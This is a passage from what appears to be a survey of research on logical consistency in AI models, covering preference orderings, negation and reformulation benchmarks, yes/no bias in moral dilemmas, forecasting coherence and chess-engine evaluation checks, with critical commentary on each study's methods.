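Many methods assume that each model's preferences fall on a single scale. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) fits one utility score per outcome to each model's choices, with random variation around each score. It reports that models' preferences are largely coherent, and more so in larger models.

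Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ordering with noise could explain the choices of seven downloadable models. Each model compared every pair of 50 items on four tasks: which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit. The first two tasks have an answer key.

The test first orders the items by average win rate. For each triple with A above B and B above C, it calculates how far the rate for A over C falls short of the larger of the rates for A over B and B over C. A positive shortfall violates strong stochastic transitivity, and the test statistic is the average shortfall.

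A finite sample will show some shortfall even if the model has a single ordering. To allow for this, the researchers fit a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their average win rates. The curve can have any shape that never falls as the gap grows. They then simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve and compare the simulated shortfalls with the real one.

The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly all combinations of model and task. This held when the researchers repeated the test separately for each wording and order. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 comparing cities to 9 points for OLMo on the runaway car. With enough data, even an excess too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant.

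Testing each order separately does not rule out position bias, because a constant bias toward the first option can create cycles, as the table above shows. The pooled data are less vulnerable to this bias because they contain both orders equally often. If the bias is a fixed bonus, the average of the two orders still rises with the gap in scores, so pooling should not create violations. The single-ordering explanation also failed on the pooled data.

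The study's handling of labels is weaker. The researchers replaced the option names with random letters so that a model's bias toward a particular letter would average out. But their published algorithm draws the two letters once for each pair of items and keeps them for every trial on that pair. If they ran it as written, a bias toward "A" over "Q" would favor the same item in every trial. This would shift the rate for each pair by a different amount, which could make the choices look inconsistent with any single ordering. Drawing new letters for every trial would avoid the problem.

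A model with a single ordering could also fail the test if its scores were noisier for some items than for others.

### Are there really several orderings?

To test whether several orderings explain the choices better than one, Chawla and colleagues fit a statistical model with up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores. In this model, each choice comes from picking one set at random and then either following it or flipping a coin. Fit to 80% of the pairs, it usually predicted the rest at least as well as a single set of scores did. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and there was little or no gain for cities and jokes.

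The number of orderings does not correspond to the size of the violations, however. On half-lives, OLMo needed only one set of scores, but its excess shortfall of nearly 8 percentage points was among the largest in the study. On the runaway car, Gemma 4 31B needed one set and gpt-oss-20b nearly four, yet Gemma had the larger excess shortfall. In these cases, something other than competing orderings must cause at least part of the violations.

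Chawla and colleagues suggest that an AI model is like a parliament, because its training text comes from millions of people with different values. This is more plausible for moral dilemmas than for facts. In the city comparisons, two of the orderings for DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third of the 50 cities, while the most common ordering placed it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. The researchers describe such cases as confusion about particular items. So a good fit with several orderings on factual tasks does not show that the model holds several points of view, and the same could be true of some moral choices.

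They also acknowledge that the fit cannot distinguish several orderings from correlated noise, where the scores of some items rise and fall together. They have not checked the orderings independently, for example by looking for different values in the models' written reasoning.

Wasson and colleagues' results fit a mixture of orderings less well. Only 13 of their 60 sets of choice rates were compatible with any such mixture, while 36 of the 60 were compatible with a single majority ranking. Chawla and colleagues' model is a mixture of orderings, so it could not exactly reproduce the 47 sets that were incompatible with one, regardless of how many orderings it used.

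This test is strict when a model is nearly certain. If the model prefers A to B 95% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, the mixture limit requires it to prefer A to C at least 90% of the time, so 89% counts as a failure. Wasson and colleagues also tested each order of presentation separately, so position bias may have caused some of the failures.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six levels of severity, the averaged choices of four of the five models fit both a single majority ranking and a mixture. Gemini's averaged choices fit a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets did, which they regard as an artifact of averaging. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any separate set.

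Averaging over severity can hide real differences because each level uses different descriptions, but averaging over the two orders is a standard correction for position bias. Averaging only over the orders would show how many of the 47 failures remain.

The evidence so far suggests that one ordering with equal, independent noise does not fully explain models' choices, but it does not establish that models have several orderings instead. A single set of scores may still be a good approximation. In Chawla and colleagues' results, one set was enough for 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. For Gemma 4 31B, the larger of the two Gemma models they tested, one set was enough on every task except jokes, which fits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence increases with model size.

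## How often models contradict a negation or reject what their answers imply

A model can answer a question correctly and then contradict itself when someone rewords it. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, measured this with CRTBench, a set of 350 question families. Each family has a base question and four reformulations whose correct answers follow from the base answer. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 98.9% of the base questions right, but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of families. o4-mini, an older OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, got all five right in 96.9% of families.

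One base question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Its reformulations are:

- **Contraposition:** the first premise becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining."
- **Double negation:** the question becomes "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"
- **Negation flip:** the question becomes "Is the ground not wet?", so the correct answer is now no.
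- **Passive voice:** the question becomes "Is the ground made wet?"

Each of the last three columns of this table gives the percentage of families in which the model correctly answered both the base question and that column's reformulation.

| Model | Base questions | Whole families | Contraposition | Double negation | Negation flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 |
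| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 |

The passive voice caused few errors, with every model scoring 94% or more, so GPT-5.4-mini's errors come mostly from logical changes to the question. Contraposition also changes the inference the model has to make. Instead of only applying a rule to a case, as with the original premise, the model has to infer that dry ground would contradict the fact that it is raining.

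GPT-5.4's family score stayed at 86.6% with more reasoning because two large changes canceled out. Its score rose from 50% to 94% on families with nested negations, but fell from 92% to 20% on quantifier families, which depend on words such as "all" and "some".

The models could also answer "cannot be determined". On the 250 quantifier questions, GPT-5.4 gave that answer 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with it, and the answer key counts all of these as wrong. Excluding the quantifier families, reasoning raises the family score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

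Gu and Chen attribute the drop to excessive caution. It could also occur because the model and the answer key use different conventions. In modern logic, "All A are B" does not imply "Some A are B", because there may be no As. If the answer key relies on this inference in some families, "cannot be determined" would be a defensible answer there.

In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on what one may infer from loose generalizations such as "birds fly". Here, too, prompting for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points among models that scored above 75% when answering directly. Most models either confused what normally follows with what must follow, or read "birds fly" as "all birds fly".

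### What a family score measures

A model passes a family only if all five answers are correct, so the score mixes accuracy with consistency. If a model answers "cannot be determined" to all five questions, its answers agree with each other, but the family still counts as inconsistent. The family score also can't be higher than the base accuracy, so Gu and Chen's finding that every model's consistency was below its accuracy is little evidence of inconsistency by itself.

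Base accuracy and the family score together limit how often a model can contradict itself. If the base answer is right but the family fails, some other answer must conflict with the base answer, so the share of families with a contradiction is at least the base accuracy minus the family score. If the base answer is wrong, the family may contain a contradiction or be consistently wrong, so the share is at most 100% minus the family score.

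| Model | Families with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6–39.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 10.6–14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.3–13.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 6.3–13.4% |
| o4-mini | 1.7–3.1% |

Reasoning may therefore have halved GPT-5.4's rate of contradiction even though its family score did not change.

These contradictions can also be shown with k = 2. CRTBench has five questions per family, but the correct answer to the base question fixes the correct answer to each reformulation, so whenever the five answers are inconsistent, some two of them conflict.

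### Tests that need three answers

Compound claims can produce inconsistencies that only show up when three answers are compared. In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) asked models about single facts and about combinations of them with "and", "or" and "not". A model should accept "p and q" exactly when it accepts both p and q. Four of the eight possible patterns of answers break this rule. In three of them, the model accepts "p and q" but rejects p or q, so two answers are enough to show the inconsistency. In the fourth, the model accepts p and q separately but rejects "p and q", so all three answers are needed. Ghosh and colleagues found that models often broke such rules, especially on complex queries.

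PROBCT, a set of tests by Richardson and colleagues, includes the three-answer version of closure under implication, which they call transitivity. One example uses the claims that a golden retriever is a dog, that every dog is a mammal, and that a golden retriever is a mammal. PROBCT also tests negation pairs and a two-answer version that omits the middle claim.

The models are pre-trained only, meaning that developers have not yet turned them into chat assistants. For each claim, Richardson and colleagues use the adjusted probability of the last word, as in their airplane example. They then treat the three probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ as independent, so the chance that the model breaks the rule is

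p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃).

A model that knows nothing and gives each claim a probability of ½ breaks the rule only one time in eight. It therefore satisfies it 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the two-answer rule and 50% for a negation pair. To correct for this, Richardson and colleagues rescale the chance of satisfying each rule so that 0 matches the know-nothing model and 1 is perfect. They also report the share of examples on which a model does better than the know-nothing model:

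| Model | Three-answer implication | Two-answer implication | Negation pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 81.0% | 79.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4% | 45.2% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.7% | 68.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 50.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 76.4% | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 20.9% |

Within each family of models, the largest model did worse than the smallest on both implication tests. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, and the scoring is another reason for caution. A model that gives two true premises probabilities of 0.9 each and their true conclusion 0.8 has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162 chance of breaking the rule. It fails because this is more than one in eight. But its probabilities are coherent, since the conclusion's uncertainty of 0.2 is no more than the sum of the premises' uncertainties.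 A model that gives the same claims probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 has a 0.081 chance of breaking the rule and passes.

The correction removes the credit for guessing but not for denying the premises. A model that gives p₁ a probability of zero gets a perfect score whatever probability it gives the conclusion. Richardson and colleagues also ran a version that requires the model to support all the true claims. This stops a model from scoring well by denying the premises but, like CRTBench, tests knowledge together with consistency.

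Coherent models do not fail the two-answer test in this way. If the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise, the chance of breaking the rule cannot exceed one in four, which is the know-nothing rate. A failure on this test therefore means that the model gave a conclusion a lower probability than the premise that implies it. Gemma 3 270M gave the broader claim a higher probability than the narrower one in 65% of examples, but Gemma 3 12B did so in only 30%.

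The violation may still reflect word choice more than belief. People who describe a golden retriever are more likely to call it a dog than a mammal, and a larger model may be better at predicting that choice. The adjustment for other plausible words may not fully remove this effect.

PROBCT follows earlier work on masked language models, which fill in blanks in sentences. In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that such models hardly distinguished "Birds can" from "Birds cannot" when filling in the next word.

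### Misreading "not" or favoring one answer

According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Llama-2 70B answered "true" both when Ghosh and colleagues asked whether an albatross is an organism and when they asked whether an albatross is not an organism. Either overlooking "not" or a tendency to say "true" to everything could explain this pair of answers.

The same ambiguity affects some results about ethics. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports that open-source models agreed 29% of the time with statements that someone should do something questionable, such as rob a store. The models disagreed 80% of the time with statements that the person should not do it. The paper concludes that the models respond to the questionable act and ignore the word "not".

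A model that ignored "not" would disagree with both statements equally often, here 71% of the time. A model that tends to disagree with any statement would also often disagree with both. The rates of 71% and 80% are close to what either explanation predicts.

Disagreeing with "they should not" is also weaker than saying "they should", because someone who thinks an action is permissible but optional can reject both. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), which uses 14 ethical scenarios, therefore treats the rate of such disagreement as an upper bound on how often a model endorses the action.

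A tester can separate the two explanations by asking questions without negation, some whose correct answer is yes and some whose correct answer is no. A model that only misreads "not" will do well on both kinds, while a model that favors one answer will do badly when the other is correct.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, ran this comparison on 29 models, mostly with reasoning turned off. Their questions involve words such as "probably" and "might". If Savir is probably going to a party, for example, he might go, but it is not certain that he will. Each question also has a negated version, such as "Is it false that…?" instead of "Is it true that…?" The results for four models show how different the causes can be:

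| Model | Plain, yes correct | Plain, no correct | Negated, yes correct | Negated, no correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% | 16.0% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 40.6% | 90.9% | 16.9% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 37.2% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.8% | 76.2% |

Qwen3 0.6B answers yes to almost every question and Granite leans toward no, whether or not the question is negated. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Opus 4.7 handle plain questions well, so their errors come from the negated versions. They don't always ignore the negation, or they would get nearly all the negated questions wrong.

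Hasan and colleagues score each model by its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes or on those whose correct answer is no, whichever is lower. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that flips a coin scores 50%. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%. Leaving out the negated questions raised this only to 10, so most of the low-scoring models do poorly even without negation.

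Accuracy also depends on the form of the negation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when a question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Across all 29 models, accuracy fell from 52.3% to 33.6%.

The low figures may partly reflect how English speakers normally use negative questions. A person who asks "Is it not correct that Ashwin will probably come?" usually expects a yes if Ashwin will probably come, but the answer key requires a no. Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 84.5% of the questions with "not" and to 23.5% of the others, as one would expect if it treats the negative questions as requests for confirmation. Some of CRTBench's questions, such as "Is the ground not wet?", are similarly ambiguous, so a negation test should use wordings like "Is it false that…?"

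### Yes/no bias in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested models on dilemmas with no agreed answer. In a study that compared the models with 490 human participants, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no". The models' decisions changed with the phrasing of the question even when the action stayed the same, a bias the human participants did not show. 404 Media reports that the researchers think companies may introduce or amplify the bias when they fine-tune models to behave well as chatbots.

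In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten models 20 moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials, and asked in some trials whether they approved of an action and in others whether they opposed it. A consistent model that says yes to one question should say no to the other. Huang's score is 0 if switching from "approve" to "oppose" doesn't change which side the model takes, and −1 if the model always answers "no" to both.

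Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". From Huang's figures, it scored about −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of these scores, −0.70, measures its bias toward the word "no", and half their difference, 0.21, measures its bias toward whichever option came last. Testing only one order would not have separated the two biases.

With yes/no answers, GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, scored only −0.08 and seemed almost unbiased. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, and balanced the labels and their order. Luna now showed a bias of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed, so it was more likely to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. A bias toward the word "no" may have canceled this out in the yes/no version. A model can therefore have a low violation rate on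 negation pairs even if it has two opposing biases.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" can also change models' moral judgments.

Answering "no" to both questions is not always a contradiction, since someone with no view neither approves nor opposes. Huang also had the models rate each course of action numerically, and found that the bias was largest in dilemmas where the two courses got similar ratings and disappeared where a model clearly favored one. But a lack of opinion would not explain why the order of "yes" and "no" matters.

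Reasoning reduced some of these biases more than others. It brought Sonnet 4.5's score closer to zero by 0.70. Luna's yes/no score hardly changed, but its bias toward affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22, an improvement that a test using only yes-or-no answers would not have shown.

Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had two judge models classify it. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and in those they always agreed on which course the model had chosen. These decisions also correlated well with the numerical ratings (median 0.87). So a model that contradicts itself in yes-or-no answers can still have a fairly stable preference. Free text is therefore the better way to test what a model would choose, while the yes/no test suits systems that will have to answer yes or no in use.

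### Missing facts or failure to combine them

A model may contradict itself because it lacks a fact and its guesses vary, or because it has every fact it needs but fails to combine them. Supplying the facts in the prompt separates these explanations by ruling out the first.

Lin and colleagues tested models on a made-up map of 20 points. They gave the models the points' coordinates, each point's distance and direction from one central point, or only the steps from each point to the next. They then asked how pairs of points lay relative to each other. The table gives the higher of the east–west and north–south error rates.

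| Model | Coordinates | Positions relative to a central point | Steps from point to point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 4.7% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| o1-mini | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 3.2% |

All three versions contain enough information to answer every question. GPT-4o made no errors with coordinates, so it could compare positions. Its errors with the steps must come from having to add up many steps. But guessing between east and west would be wrong only about half the time, so an error rate of 72.7% suggests that something else went wrong too, such as reversed directions.

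When Lin and colleagues asked which of two works of art came first, without supplying facts, GPT-4o had an inconsistency score of 4.2% and o4-mini 14.7%. Compared with GPT-4o, o4-mini was far better at combining supplied facts but less consistent about dates it had to recall. Missing or uncertain knowledge is a likely reason. Position bias may also add to the scores, because they count cases in which a model gives incompatible answers to "Is A before B?" and "Is B before A?"

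Lin and colleagues' family-tree test also includes all the necessary facts in the prompt. The prompt describes 11 people through ten relationships, such as who is whose father or wife, and the model has to work out how the others are related. Error rates were 2% for o4-mini, 10% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1's answers made the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother. Either answer could be true on its own, but they can't both be true of one person.

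## Checking forecasts and chess evaluations that have no answer key

The best AI forecasting systems now predict near-term events about as well as human experts, but their forecasts for related events often contradict each other. Researchers have measured how often this happens and tested whether inconsistent forecasters are less accurate on questions with an answer key.

### How current forecasters do

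The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the superforecasters last made forecasts for this benchmark in 2024. On the site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference well within chance, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

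In *ForecastGym* (2026), Tao, Li and Fan recorded search results for 150 open questions in September 2026 and later gave the same results to four language models. All four were still less accurate than prediction market prices. Conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election, may also be harder. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year earlier.

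*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, with access to web search. For each of 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, another model wrote the negation, a series of progressively broader events and, where possible, a full list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen.

On negation pairs, GPT-5.1's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.047, equivalent to missing a total of 1 by about 0.22. On the full lists, the error was 0.224, equivalent to a miss of about 0.47. Longer lists give errors more chances to add up. With forecast errors as large as those in the negation pairs, a list would need nine or ten outcomes to miss by 0.47 if the errors were independent, or four or five if they all went in the same direction. The lists cover only 369 of the questions, so some of the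 difference may also come from the choice of questions.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used stock returns to check every logical relation among a group of forecasts at once. They asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in certain ranges. Four ranges and their combinations give 14 questions, each asked in a fresh session. The score is the largest profit per dollar staked that an opponent can guarantee by betting against the forecasts. It equals the smallest d for which changing each forecast by at most d can make them all coherent.

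In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to a small change in either direction. Any two of these figures are compatible, but all three are not, because the first two add up to 0.7833 instead of 0.8167. Raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them consistent, so the score is 0.0111.

The average inconsistency score ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. At least one of Mistral's forecasts typically had to move by about 20 percentage points to make its answers consistent. Even gpt-oss-120b did worse when questions linked two stocks or two days. Adding questions can never lower this score, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely they were linked. The closely linked sets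 scored 0.001 to 0.002 higher. When they put all 14 questions about one stock into a single prompt, gpt-oss-120b's inconsistency almost disappeared, so the test is much easier when a model can see the related questions.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested newer models on a rule that takes at least five answers to check. A model reads some records, such as a news source's reports and past accuracy, and gives the probability that a claim is true. In separate sessions, it gives the probability that the source is careful, the probability that it is careless, and the probability of the claim in each case. The direct answer should equal the average of the last two, weighted by how likely each kind of source is.

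GPT-6.1 Sol missed this by 1.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. Five other models did worse, and the largest gaps came on questions that combined several claims and described the evidence only in words. The models almost always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Potash's models had all the evidence in the prompt, while Yuan and colleagues' forecaster ran a new web search for each question, so its forecasts for an event and its negation could be based on different articles.

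### GPT-4 in 2023

Fluri and colleagues ran an early version of these tests on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, with 380 questions about events up to 2050. They asked each question several times and took the median answer. Their four checks included Bayes' rule, which requires that

F(A given B) × F(B) = F(B given A) × F(A),

because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. They called a violation strong if its score was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

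| Check | Material | k | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 pairs | 2 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 questions, three paraphrases each | 2 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as the 100-meter record | 50 quantities, five years each | 2 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 sets of four questions | 4 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

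The last row looks much worse partly because of the scoring. For negation, the score is how far the two forecasts are from adding up to 1. For Bayes' rule, it is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over 0.04 already counts as strong. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4, and each event 0.5 given the other. The products are 0.25 and 0.20, which counts as a strong violation. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for a negation pair are off by 0.1, twice as much, but don't count as a strong violation.

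GPT-4's 58.8% on Bayes' rule and 10.9% on negation therefore do not show that it was five times worse at Bayes' rule. Comparing the two models on the same check avoids this problem. GPT-4 had less than half as many strong violations as GPT-3.5-turbo on the first three checks, but only slightly fewer on Bayes' rule.

Fluri and colleagues measured how much of this was chance by repeating the paraphrase test with the exact same question asked four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. The control covers only paraphrases, so it does not measure how much randomness contributed to the Bayes results, where each score combines four noisy answers.

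Repeating a question was also not enough to remove inconsistency in later work, though noise played a larger role in some models than in others. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, 95% of gpt-oss-120b's answers were identical in all five repetitions, so averaging them helped only a little. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of each gap persisted across all three. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 on the log-odds scale (about 6 percentage points for forecasts near 50%). Most of GLM's gaps changed with the wording, so averaging over wordings would shrink them, but Gemini's had a clear persistent part that averaging would not remove.

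### Chess engines

Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any human. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Each of their chess checks compares two answers that should be equal. For instance, if a position has no pawns and castling is not possible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same.

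Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 random positions of this kind, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. The rating should also stay about the same after the engine's recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%.

Letting the engine search eight times as many moves ahead of each rating reduced such failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

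A targeted search can find more serious failures than random sampling. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that starts from 1,000 random boards, keeps those whose ratings change most when the board is turned, and recombines and alters them over up to 20 generations. Among 50,000 random positions, 0.01% had a rating change above 0.75. Among the same number from the genetic search, 0.09% did, and two reruns found 0.2% and 0.08%. However, only 9% of the genetic search's positions had a change above 0.05, compared with 15% of the random ones. A targeted search is better at showing how badly an engine can fail, but unlike random sampling, it doesn't estimate how often the engine fails on a given kind of position.

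Equally strong chess engines can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, one that rates positions with a neural network and one that uses hand-written rules, and gave each enough search to match Leela's strength. Across the four checks, the neural version had between 1.6 and 3.4 times as many rating changes above 0.25 as the hand-written version. But the hand-written version needed about 50 times as much search, and it was no longer more consistent when the researchers cut its search to the same amount as the neural version's.

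### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

Paleka and colleagues asked whether a forecaster's inconsistency today predicts its errors later. They tested eight models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. They ran models with and without step-by-step prompting and gave each forecaster the 5,000 question sets described earlier, except o1-preview, which got fewer.

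They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. For each rule, the table gives the share of question sets in which o1-mini broke it, then the correlation, across forecasters, between violations and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate. All figures use the arbitrage metric.

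| Check | k | o1-mini, forecasting sites | o1-mini, news | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 2 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 2 | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 2 | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 3 | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 3 | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | 3 | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | 3 | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
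| AndOr | 4 | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| CondCond | 4 | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | 4 | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks together | | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

o1-mini broke rules with two, three and four answers about equally often, so a larger k did not make a check harder to pass. Its 58% on negation is not comparable with GPT-4's 10.9% in 2023, because Paleka and colleagues count much smaller gaps as violations and used different questions.

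"Cond", the conditional-probability check, and its longer version "CondCond" correlate most strongly with accuracy. One likely reason is that a forecaster cannot pass them by answering 50% to everything, as it can with the negation check. Alexander reports that conditional questions were also difficult for AI systems, so these checks may separate strong forecasters from weak ones better than easier checks do. "ExpEvidence" also uses conditional forecasts, but a forecaster can pass it by always answering 50%, and it hardly correlates with accuracy.

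### How solid is the correlation?

The correlations come from few forecasters. If there were 16, two for each model, and all were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.92 would run from about 0.78 to 0.97. The interval would run from about 0 to 0.79 for the overall correlation of 0.49 on news questions, and from about −0.73 to 0.17 for the negation correlation of −0.36. The real uncertainty is greater, because two forecasters built on the same model are not independent. The negative correlation for negation is therefore weak evidence that consistency on that check goes with worse forecasts, and the overall correlation might also be much smaller than measured.

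Picking the best of ten checks after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate how strong that check is. This is less of a concern for "Cond", because its correlation is at least 0.69 on both sets of questions and with both of Paleka and colleagues' metrics. But the same forecasters answered both sets, so the second set is not an independent replication.

Better models may simply be better at everything, including consistency and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues checked this with MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam for language models. Error rates on its college-level questions correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news. The overall arbitrage score's correlations were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, and with so few forecasters those differences could be due to chance. The correlations for "Cond", 0.92 and 0.71, are well above the exam's,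 but showing that this check adds information would require comparing forecasters with similar exam results.

Andrews and Sarkar found an even stronger link among their 15 models, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy. The models' consistency varied about a hundredfold, but their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the stock returns in training, which would distort their accuracy scores.

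Part of this link is arithmetic, because Andrews and Sarkar measured consistency and accuracy on the same questions. If a model forecasts 0.5 for P and 0.6 for not-P, lowering both by 0.05 makes them consistent and improves their average Brier score by 0.0025, whether or not P happens. For any inconsistent set of forecasts for such events, a nearby consistent set is certain to get a better total score. Inconsistency therefore adds to the error directly, in addition to anything it reveals about the forecaster's knowledge.

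Comparing answers from the same model controls for differences in general ability between models. Potash could make this comparison because every question had an exact correct probability. Within each of the seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth when the gap was above 0.5 on the log-odds scale as when it was at most 0.1.

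Potash points out that this too is partly arithmetic, because a model's direct answer and the figure implied by its other answers cannot both be close to the truth if they are far apart. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers were inconsistent, its direct forecast was usually further off than the implied figure, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the implied figure had the larger average error. Some questions may also be harder in ways that cause both gaps and errors.

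Experiments can test whether changing a forecaster's accuracy also changes its consistency, and vice versa. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts also reduced its violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues made a forecaster more consistent on some checks but found no reliable gain in accuracy.

### Questions that nobody can score yet

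Testing forecasters on past events is quick, but the outcome may leak into the test. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the events, with filters meant to exclude later pages. For up to 92% of the questions, the search results nearly stated the outcome. For example, a website may replace a preview of a game with a report of the result and keep the original date. Yuan and colleagues relied on date filters from another search provider, so leaks may have made GPT-5.1 look more accurate than it was. Leaks would probably also have made it look more consistent, since a forecaster that knows the outcome can answer close to 0 or 1 every time.

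Questions about the future avoid this problem. Paleka and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,000 question sets from 900 made-up questions that resolve by the end of 2028. A tester can measure a model's consistency violations on it today and compare them with the model's accuracy once the questions resolve. The researchers call it a prototype and published results only for GPT-4o. They suggest that the link between consistency and accuracy may hold over such long periods, but their evidence comes from questions that resolved within a few months.

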